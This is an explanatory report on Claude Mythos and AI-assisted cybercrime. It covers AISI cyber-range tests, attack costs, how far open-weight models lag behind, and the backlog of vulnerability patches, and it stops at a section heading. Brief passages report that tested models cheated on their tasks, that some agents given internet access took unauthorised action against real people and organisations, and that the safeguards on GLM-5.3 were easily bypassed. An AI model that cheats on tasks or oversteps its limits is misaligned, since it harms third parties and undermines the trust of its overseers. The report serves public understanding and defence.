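# The Irish Times explainer of May 2026 on Claude Mythos and the threat of AI-assisted cybercrime

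## What the explainer argued and what prompted it

On 28 May 2026 The Irish Times, a daily newspaper based in Dublin, ran an explainer on Claude Mythos, an artificial intelligence model from the American company Anthropic. It argued that advances like this one could greatly increase the cyber threat from criminals. It also covered what that would mean for companies, regulators, the State and the public, and expected a debate on the subject in Ireland and internationally. The article's summary states the argument and the topics covered, but not the reasoning that connects them. In a December editorial on online security, The Irish Times (2026) warned that new frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) "look like they will create serious threats".

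The explainer was about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. In June, after the explainer appeared, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to selected users and a related model, Claude Fable 5, for general use, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

Earlier Irish press coverage suggests what was at stake for the four audiences. Companies mostly faced repairs. The Irish Times' *Irish banks left with work to do on cyber security amid Mythos* (2026), from 28 April, reported widespread expectations of a "slew of software updates" to close the gaps Mythos had uncovered. It also cited a survey of Europe's 100 largest financial institutions by the consultancy Security Scorecard, in which Ireland, Italy and Switzerland had the biggest proportion of C-rated firms, which are about five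 times more likely to suffer a breach than A-rated ones. The ratings reflect ordinary habits, such as how promptly a firm installs updates, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, although slow updating is riskier if somebody is finding flaws faster.

An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) on 19 April reported that national regulators across the EU had seen Anthropic's published technical material but had no wider engagement with the company. The Irish Examiner's *Certainty on cyber defence is paramount* warned that planned cybersecurity laws might not pass the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, before the summer recess, with Ireland due to take over the EU presidency on 1 July. The public was also affected, because people have to install updates on their own devices and depend on the companies that hold their data.

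### How an attack runs, and why skill used to limit crime

A criminal attack on an organisation's network tends to go through the same few stages. The attacker first looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an outsider could use. Most flaws only make a program misbehave, so the attacker then needs an exploit, a working method or program that turns the misbehaviour into something useful, such as control of the machine. The exploit gets the attacker into a computer on the edge of the network, which rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker then spreads by gaining greater privileges and moving from one machine to another. The last stage is making money, for example with ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment for it. Attackers who have a stolen password, or who can fool an employee with an email, may not need to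 look for a flaw.

Defenders fix a vulnerability with a patch, a software update that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch for it exists. Even after the maker releases a patch, users remain open to attack until they install it. The exposure window is the time between attackers becoming able to use a vulnerability and users installing the patch. Much of the argument about AI and crime depends on whether that window grows or shrinks.

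Much of this work used to need people who were hard to find. A writer for RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, named skill as one of the biggest barriers to serious cybercrime, because a sophisticated attack took technical expertise, patience and experimentation. Ransomware gangs and "cybercrime-as-a-service" platforms, which supply criminals with tools they could not build themselves, had lowered the barrier somewhat, but a gap remained between the average criminal and a highly capable operator. In the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz explains that an attack rarely works on the first try, so somebody has to test it, work out why it failed, adjust it and try again. He adds that earlier models could already write phishing emails or find flaws in code. The new element is autonomy, because a model that can plan, act, observe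 the result and correct itself can repeat those steps without a person.

The limit on crime was therefore economic as well as technical. An attack is profitable if the expected ransom (the sum demanded multiplied by the chance of getting it) exceeds the cost of the work. When the work takes weeks of a scarce specialist's time, only large victims are worth attacking. If computing time can replace most of those weeks, a small firm or a school may become worth attacking too, and one specialist can run several attacks at once. The model only has to be cheap and good enough to attack the victim in question, not better than the best human attacker.

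### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme, also called Project Glasswing, that gives selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic judged that AI models could now find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Over a few weeks, its staff had used Mythos Preview to identify thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human steering.

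Three of the flaws, all patched by the time of the announcement, illustrate this. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the model linked several vulnerabilities so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The Linux case is the closest to what a criminal needs, because the model both found the flaws and turned them into a working exploit, which also covers part of the spreading stage.

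Outsiders could check these three. For many of the others Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the company publishes the details anyone can recompute it and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. This is a sensible way to avoid tipping off attackers. It also meant that readers in the spring of 2026 had to take most of the thousands on trust, from a company that was going to sell the model. (Anthropic set a price for participants of $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, a token being a fragment of text, to apply once their free credits ran out.)

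Anthropic describes Mythos as a general-purpose model whose cyber abilities result from its skill at coding and reasoning, though some coverage treated it as a purpose-built security tool. The World Economic Forum's *AI speeds cybercrime by exposing flaws, and other cybersecurity news* (2026), for example, described it as "developed to counter cyberattacks". The difference matters for the explainer's thesis because, if hacking ability comes with coding ability, any company that trains a better programming model may also end up with a better hacking model, even if it doesn't want one. Anthropic was not the only company in this position. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Democratizing cybercrime* notes that OpenAI, in its own report, rated GPT-5.4 "high" for cybersecurity risk.

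Anthropic restricted access because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It intended to test new safeguards on a less risky model first, and aimed eventually to release Mythos-class models at scale. In the meantime, defenders would get a head start, which the company did not expect to last because "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the arrangement a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

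The head start went to eleven named partners besides Anthropic, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to them, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report on the results within 90 days. The World Economic Forum reported in June that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in a month. European supervisors soon raised the point that one of the launch partners, JPMorganChase, is a large American bank.

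### From the announcement to the article

The following events were public by the time the explainer appeared, so an Irish reader could already have known about them. They do not establish why the newspaper covered the subject when it did.

- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- **Mid-April:** Irish Examiner's *Powerful AI should not be released without safeguards* reports that Trump administration officials have called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, and that British financial regulators are holding urgent talks of their own.
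- **13 April:** Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (the Irish NCSC) states that the capabilities Anthropic describes "appear to represent a significant change" in how people find and patch vulnerabilities. It has reviewed the published material only, as the model is unavailable for independent testing. RTÉ's *Irish cybersecurity watchdog issues update on new Anthropic AI model* carries the news.
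- **14 April:** The Irish NCSC repeats this assessment before the communications committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament.
- **19 April:** The Irish Times calls self-regulation of AI "a dangerous myth" in the headline of its editorial.
- **13 May:** Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) tells euro-area banks to prepare quickly for AI-assisted attacks, although they have no access to Mythos. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," Elderson says, in Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).
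- **18 May:** The Financial Times reports that Anthropic will brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, on weaknesses the model has identified. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a paper from the Spanish foundation Funcas.
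- **24 May:** An entry in OECD's *ECB Convenes Emergency Meeting Over AI Cyber Threat to Banks* (2026) has the ECB calling banks to an urgent meeting about the model, and notes that no actual attack has taken place. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details.
- **27 May:** The Central Bank of Ireland publishes its Financial Stability Review. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Global risks to Irish financial system have intensified* (2026) lists increasing cyber risks beside an energy shock and a possible market correction, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Stability Review 2026 I* (2026) connects them with geopolitical tension and rapid developments in AI.
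- **28 May:** The Irish Times publishes the explainer.

### Four claims that evidence can test

"A whole new level" has no unit. It could mean more attacks, costlier attacks, or attacks on people whom criminals used to leave alone, and any of these could happen without the others. The word "could" also makes the thesis hard to refute. Taken together with the article's four audiences, however, it implies four more definite claims:

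1. AI can now do work that used to need a skilled attacker.
2. Criminals will get that ability.
3. Defenders will not keep up.
4. Existing rules and institutions are not enough.

Controlled tests are the best evidence on whether AI can do a skilled attacker's work. Testers set up a cyber range, a simulated network on which an attack harms nobody, and record how far a model gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* stresses that the networks were small and weakly defended, with no human defenders. Because the people who run such tests are experts, the result doesn't show whether the model would let a beginner do an expert's work or only make experts faster. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic’s Mythos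 moment* (2026) predicted that attacks on simple systems would need little human input, while attacks on well-secured ones would still need an experienced attacker.

Whether criminals will have something like Mythos Preview has to be judged from recorded attacks in which investigators find traces of AI use, and from how quickly comparable abilities reach models that criminals can use, not from tests of Mythos Preview itself. Criminals might bypass the safeguards on a public model, steal access to a restricted one, or wait for the abilities to reach an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its maker's control. The release of Fable 5 in June gives some support to the claim that criminals will get such abilities, since Clyde & Co saw it as a sign that Mythos-level capabilities were starting to leave the closed preview. But Fable 5 came with additional safeguards, and its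 public sale does not by itself mean that a ransomware gang can use it for attacks.

Whether defenders keep up is the most contested of the four, because both sides can use the same model. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla has fixed them, so attackers can never use them again, whereas a flaw that an attacker finds stops being useful against anyone who installs the patch. By this reasoning, defenders should win in the long run, at least for software that somebody maintains. The short run is harder for them, because they have to confirm each flaw, write a patch that does not break anything else, and get it installed on machines whose owners may be slow or absent, while an attacker needs only one flaw that is still open. Banco de España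 (2026), Spain's central bank, considered the balance between AI-driven attack and defence uncertain and also worried about the technical quality of rushed fixes. Data on how long patches take and how soon attacks follow the disclosure of a flaw can settle more of this question than the number of flaws found.

Judging whether rules and institutions are adequate requires looking at legal texts, the dates from which they apply, and what authorities were able to do when the model appeared. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime judged that the pace of development "now far exceeds" legislation and safeguards, a claim too general to test as it stands. Two EU laws already put duties on the likely victims. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) obliges financial firms to manage technology risk, and the NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for essential and important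 organisations. The complaint in an Irish Times editorial in April concerned powers over the company that builds the model, which are separate from a bank's duty to patch its systems. According to the editorial, Anthropic's position was that a model available to only about 40 technology companies did not have to go through the normal regulatory steps.

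## Controlled tests of what AI models can do in a cyberattack

The claim that AI can do a skilled attacker's work is the easiest of the four to test. AISI has been testing it since 2023, using harder targets as the models improved. In spring 2024, the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks.

### AISI's April tests of Mythos Preview

AISI tests single skills with capture-the-flag challenges. The testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a system with a planted weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. AISI sorts the challenges into four levels by the experience a person would need. The lowest suits somebody with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the highest, expert level, usually takes a specialist with ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later,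 according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time.

Other publications give 68.6% for the same model, a figure from AISI's comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. The difference between the top two was within the margin of error. The gap between 73% and 68.6% probably means little as well, because there are few expert-level challenges (8 of the 70 that AISI uses for comparisons over time), so a handful of different outcomes moves the percentage by several points. On either figure, Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic led OpenAI for about three weeks, from the Mythos announcement until the release of GPT-5.5.

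AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether a model can link such skills into a whole attack. The range has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

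Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The name "Mythos Preview" covers at least two versions of different strength, which helps explain why published accounts of the model disagree.

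Ten attempts is a small sample. If each attempt had the same chance of success, 3 successes in 10 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true rate. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur only about one time in forty, as would three or fewer at 65%. The newer checkpoint's 6 in 10 gives an interval of 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that chance could account for some or all of the apparent improvement on The Last Ones. However, the newer version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, where the older one had failed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

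### What a successful attack costs

If the chance of success per attempt is *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average for one success, or about 3.3 at the observed rate of 0.3. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at that rate an attacker would need seven attempts to have at least a 90% chance of succeeding.

Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of each attempt in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They assumed that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. With Mythos Preview, it would cost $5,000 to $10,000, depending on how many of the tokens are output, which costs more than input. It would cost about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap ones such as DeepSeek.

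At 3.3 attempts per success, one takeover of The Last Ones with Mythos Preview would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000. Uncertainty in the success rate widens that range to about $8,000 to $150,000. The same work takes an expert 20 hours, so the first range comes to between $830 and $1,670 per hour of human work replaced. At those prices, a criminal who could hire an expert would probably do better to hire one.

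However, the BIS estimate is probably too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the cost of a 100-million-token run on its ranges at roughly $85 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That is less than a tenth of the $1,000 to $2,000 that the BIS bulletin implies for a frontier model other than Mythos. The difference is probably because a model working on a long task processes its own history again at every step, and AI companies charge much less for text that the model has just processed. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much to run as Opus, as the bulletin assumes, an attempt would cost about $425 and a success about $1,400, or $70 per hour of expert work. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and whether AI is cheaper than a human attacker depends on which is more accurate.

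Both sums leave out a good deal:

- AISI started the model inside the network. A criminal would first have to get in, or buy access from somebody who had.
- Multiplying by 3.3 assumes that attempts are independent and that failures carry no penalty. In a real company, a failed attempt may alert the staff, who can then close the route for the next one. A model that cannot get past some obstacle in one company's network may also fail there every time, however often the attacker pays for another run.
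- There is no charge for the person who sets up the model and chooses the victim, or for collecting the ransom.
- Criminals could not buy Mythos Preview at any price, at least not legitimately.

Some of the errors run the other way, because a failed run may stop long before it has used its 100 million tokens.

### Zero Energy, a harder range

The Last Ones was an easy target partly because it was small and had no defenders. It also had little defensive software, the testers had planted flaws for the model to find, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI said it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and that it would build harder ranges.

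The hardest of these is Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had compromised it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The head of AISI, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

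*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

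The following table compares the results, with 95% intervals calculated in the same way as for the April test.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
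| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

(The GPT-5.5 result comes from the news site Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.)

The difference from April is too large for small samples to explain. The cost matters at least as much, because $168 is a measured figure for a harder target and hardly needs to be multiplied to account for failed attempts. It is also much closer to AISI's July prices than to those in the BIS bulletin. At that price, computing costs would no longer protect a small firm from an attacker who had such a model and a way into the network.

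Zero Energy removed two limits of the April testing, the weak security controls and the planted route. But there was still nobody watching the network or responding to the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra.

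The result is also relevant to whether AI could let a beginner do an expert's work, because the skill of the person who starts a model matters less if the model then needs no help. But experts set up these runs, and a trial comparing novices attempting the same tasks with and without a model would be a more direct test.

### What a range can and cannot show

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can either find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached this level.

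*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is less clear-cut. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, judged that attackers using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, because the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets. But it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Part of the difference may come from what "hardened" means, since a network that follows many good practices can still be easier to break into than one that follows all of them.

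Irregular's scores for separate skills point to another gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. On evasion, or avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. An undefended range hardly tests evasion, so AISI's ranges may show rapid progress partly because they measure the skills that are improving and leave out one that isn't. For a bank with a security team on duty around the clock, this is a strong reason to be cautious about the December result. It is less reassuring for a small company where nobody would notice an intruder for days.

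All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI examined also took shortcuts or broke the rules of its cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A shortcut that worked only because of a quirk in the test could inflate a model's score, but one that would work on a real network is a method criminals could use too. A reader needs to know which kind the models took before discounting the results.

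Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its 100-million-token limit in April, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. AISI later confirmed that raising such limits changes the measured ability of AI agents and how quickly the most advanced models appear to be improving. Models tested without internet access also lack a resource that a human attacker would have. AISI therefore allowed internet access in a test of seven models over 122 runs. Some of the agents then took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, which shows that more realistic tests can themselves be dangerous.

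It is disputed how unusual the progress of 2026 was. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a year, the length would nearly triple at the slower rate and grow almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend. AISI left open whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

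The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, argues instead that the cyber abilities of these models follow a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump, though it accepts that they pose credible risks. The disagreement is partly about which trend line to draw, and the Forum's members have an interest in their products seeming predictable. But if the Forum is right, defenders are hardly better off, because a steady trend this steep means that models much better than Mythos Preview would follow within months.

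### How soon open-weight models catch up

Almost all the results so far come from closed models, which their makers can monitor, restrict or withdraw. AISI tests models with their safeguards off. This is artificial for a closed model but realistic for an open-weight one, because users can remove its safeguards. The lag between closed and open models therefore gives a rough idea of how long defenders have before an ability is available to anyone.

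AISI measured this gap by finding which closed model each open model matched. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks and like Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the ranges. These results and those for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

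The research group Epoch AI repeated the exercise in October 2026 with an index that combines scores on different cyber tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had calculated an average lag of four months for AI in general, so the lag seems to be longer for cyber.

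If Epoch AI's 6 to 7 months are counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, an open-weight model of the same ability would arrive between early October and early November 2026. AISI's wider range of 4 to 7 months starts in early August. On these estimates, defenders had two to five months left when The Irish Times published its explainer at the end of May.

The lag is only an estimate. It is an average across tests on which the gap between open and closed models varies, and AISI considered its own ranges weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it had fewer of them. AISI also warned in July that its figure was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Every closed model it had matched to an open one dated from February or earlier. The lag could grow if those jumps came from something hard to copy, such as much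 more computing power. It could also shrink, and AISI thought its method slightly underestimated open models because it had made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

Later events fit the estimate fairly well, though the evidence on GLM-5.3 conflicts. On 29 September, in an Anthropic analysis titled *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had predicted that such abilities would spread, so its judgement needs some independent support. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed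 American models. In its own assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

That rating does not mean GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's index suggests it did not. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September, and 6 to 7 months earlier is March at the latest, before Mythos Preview appeared. A model may well be able to do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less reliably or on fewer targets.

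On 8 December, AISI published better evidence in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which published its weights in November. On three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, about five months earlier. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview in cyber tests. An open-weight model had therefore probably reached Mythos Preview's level within seven months of Preview's announcement in April. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range.

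OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the same lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight model with the ability Astra showed on Zero Energy between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This estimate is weaker than the one for Mythos Preview because it assumes that open-weight developers can keep up with another large jump.

Price is unlikely to hold criminals back once a suitable model is available. At the prices AISI used in July, a 100-million-token run cost about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both models were weaker than Mythos Preview, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on The Last Ones as a closed model released seven months before it. But an attacker who can make dozens of attempts for the price of one on a frontier model can tolerate a low success rate, as long as the victims do not notice the failed attempts.

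## Flaws found in real software and the work they make for companies

Whether defenders can keep up depends on what happens to a flaw after it is found. Project Glasswing has produced the most data on this because Anthropic publishes running counts of the flaws its models find and the flaws that the software's makers fix. AI was already being used to find flaws before April 2026. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the AI think tank IAPS, Google's Project Zero was the first to find an unknown vulnerability with an AI model, in 2024. Through most of 2025, such finds numbered in the single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500.

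### What Project Glasswing found

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is the programme's best-known result and the hardest to check, because Anthropic withheld the details to protect users who had not yet installed fixes. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

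Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, is better documented. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. At the 62.4% rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical, assuming the reviewers did not start with the most convincing reports.

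Fixes came much more slowly. The following table compares the May figures, which Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with Anthropic's (2026) figures for November.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
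| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share with a patch doubled, but the number still open tripled. Between the two dates Anthropic sent maintainers about 150 reports a week and counted about 23 patches a week. The comparison is rough, because the November figures cover all Claude models, patches lag behind reports, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some probably need no patch.

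By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had been reported to maintainers, leaving about 4,100 still to be reported. Some of those will be duplicates or already known. Anthropic blames limited capacity for the delay, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, have asked it to slow down.

Companies that fix their own code have been faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. This suggests that the main shortage is of people with the time and authority to change the code. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

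Severity ratings for the flaws vary with who does the rating. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. About five months into the programme, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude had put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers are better placed to know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, but they may also be inclined to play down flaws in their own work.

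Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its public ledger of individual findings listed only 202 as fixed. Bruce Schneier had already complained, in the Schneier on Security post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that there was "something fishy about the data" and that almost nothing had been patched. The flaws that software makers have publicly confirmed are therefore better evidence than Anthropic's totals.

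### Old flaws in FFmpeg, FreeBSD and Firefox

The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, the video software, shows that a flaw can be very hard to find without being very dangerous. Carlini and colleagues traced it to an error in code from 2003 that became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. The researchers did not consider the flaw critical and thought an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost only about $10,000 and also found other flaws.

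A flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, was more dangerous. It was in the part that shares files over a network, and Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that took complete control of the machine. According to the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), the flaw affected every supported version. The project credited Nicholas Carlini "using Claude" and released both the warning and the fix on 26 March.

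Carlini and colleagues report that an attacker did not need to log in. But according to the impact statement in the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD VuXML*, only logged-in users can take over the system's core, and only on servers with a particular component loaded, though an attacker can trigger the underlying error without logging in. A company deciding how urgently to patch would want to know which is right, because many more people can reach a server than have an account on it.

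*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives Mozilla's ratings for the 271 flaws it fixed in Firefox 150: 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. Mozilla doesn't usually build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use such a flaw, and one is rarely enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs each website in a sealed-off process that the attacker must also escape. Mozilla's logs show the models repeatedly trying one way out that engineers had closed in an earlier redesign. The bugs Mozilla fixed with the help of AI models included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

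Fixing the flaws took considerable work even at Mozilla, which has its own security team. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

### From a report to an installed patch

A flaw that a friendly researcher finds normally goes through five steps:

1. The researcher reports it privately to the software's maker. By convention, the details stay secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maker is quicker.
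2. The maker checks the report by reproducing the fault, working out whether an outsider could reach it, and rating its severity.
3. The maker writes a patch and tests that it does not break anything else. For the serious flaws Mythos Preview found in open-source software, this took two weeks on average.
4. The maker publishes the patch, often with a warning that gives the flaw a public number called a CVE identifier (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).
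5. Each company that uses the software installs the patch.

Defenders have the advantage until publication if no attacker has found the same flaw, but they cannot count on that. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so other people were probably finding some of the same ones.

Publishing a patch protects the people who install it but puts everyone else at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the new version with the old one and use the changed lines to find the flaw. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only a CVE identifier and a reference to the published code change, and it wrote working exploits without help. One, for the Linux kernel, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

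In a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other protections, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real browser.

Suppose a company installs a patch 32 days after publication. If attackers need 14 days to build an exploit, the exposure window is 18 days. If they need only one day, the window grows to 31 days. To get back to 18 days, the company would have to install patches within 19 days.

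### A growing backlog

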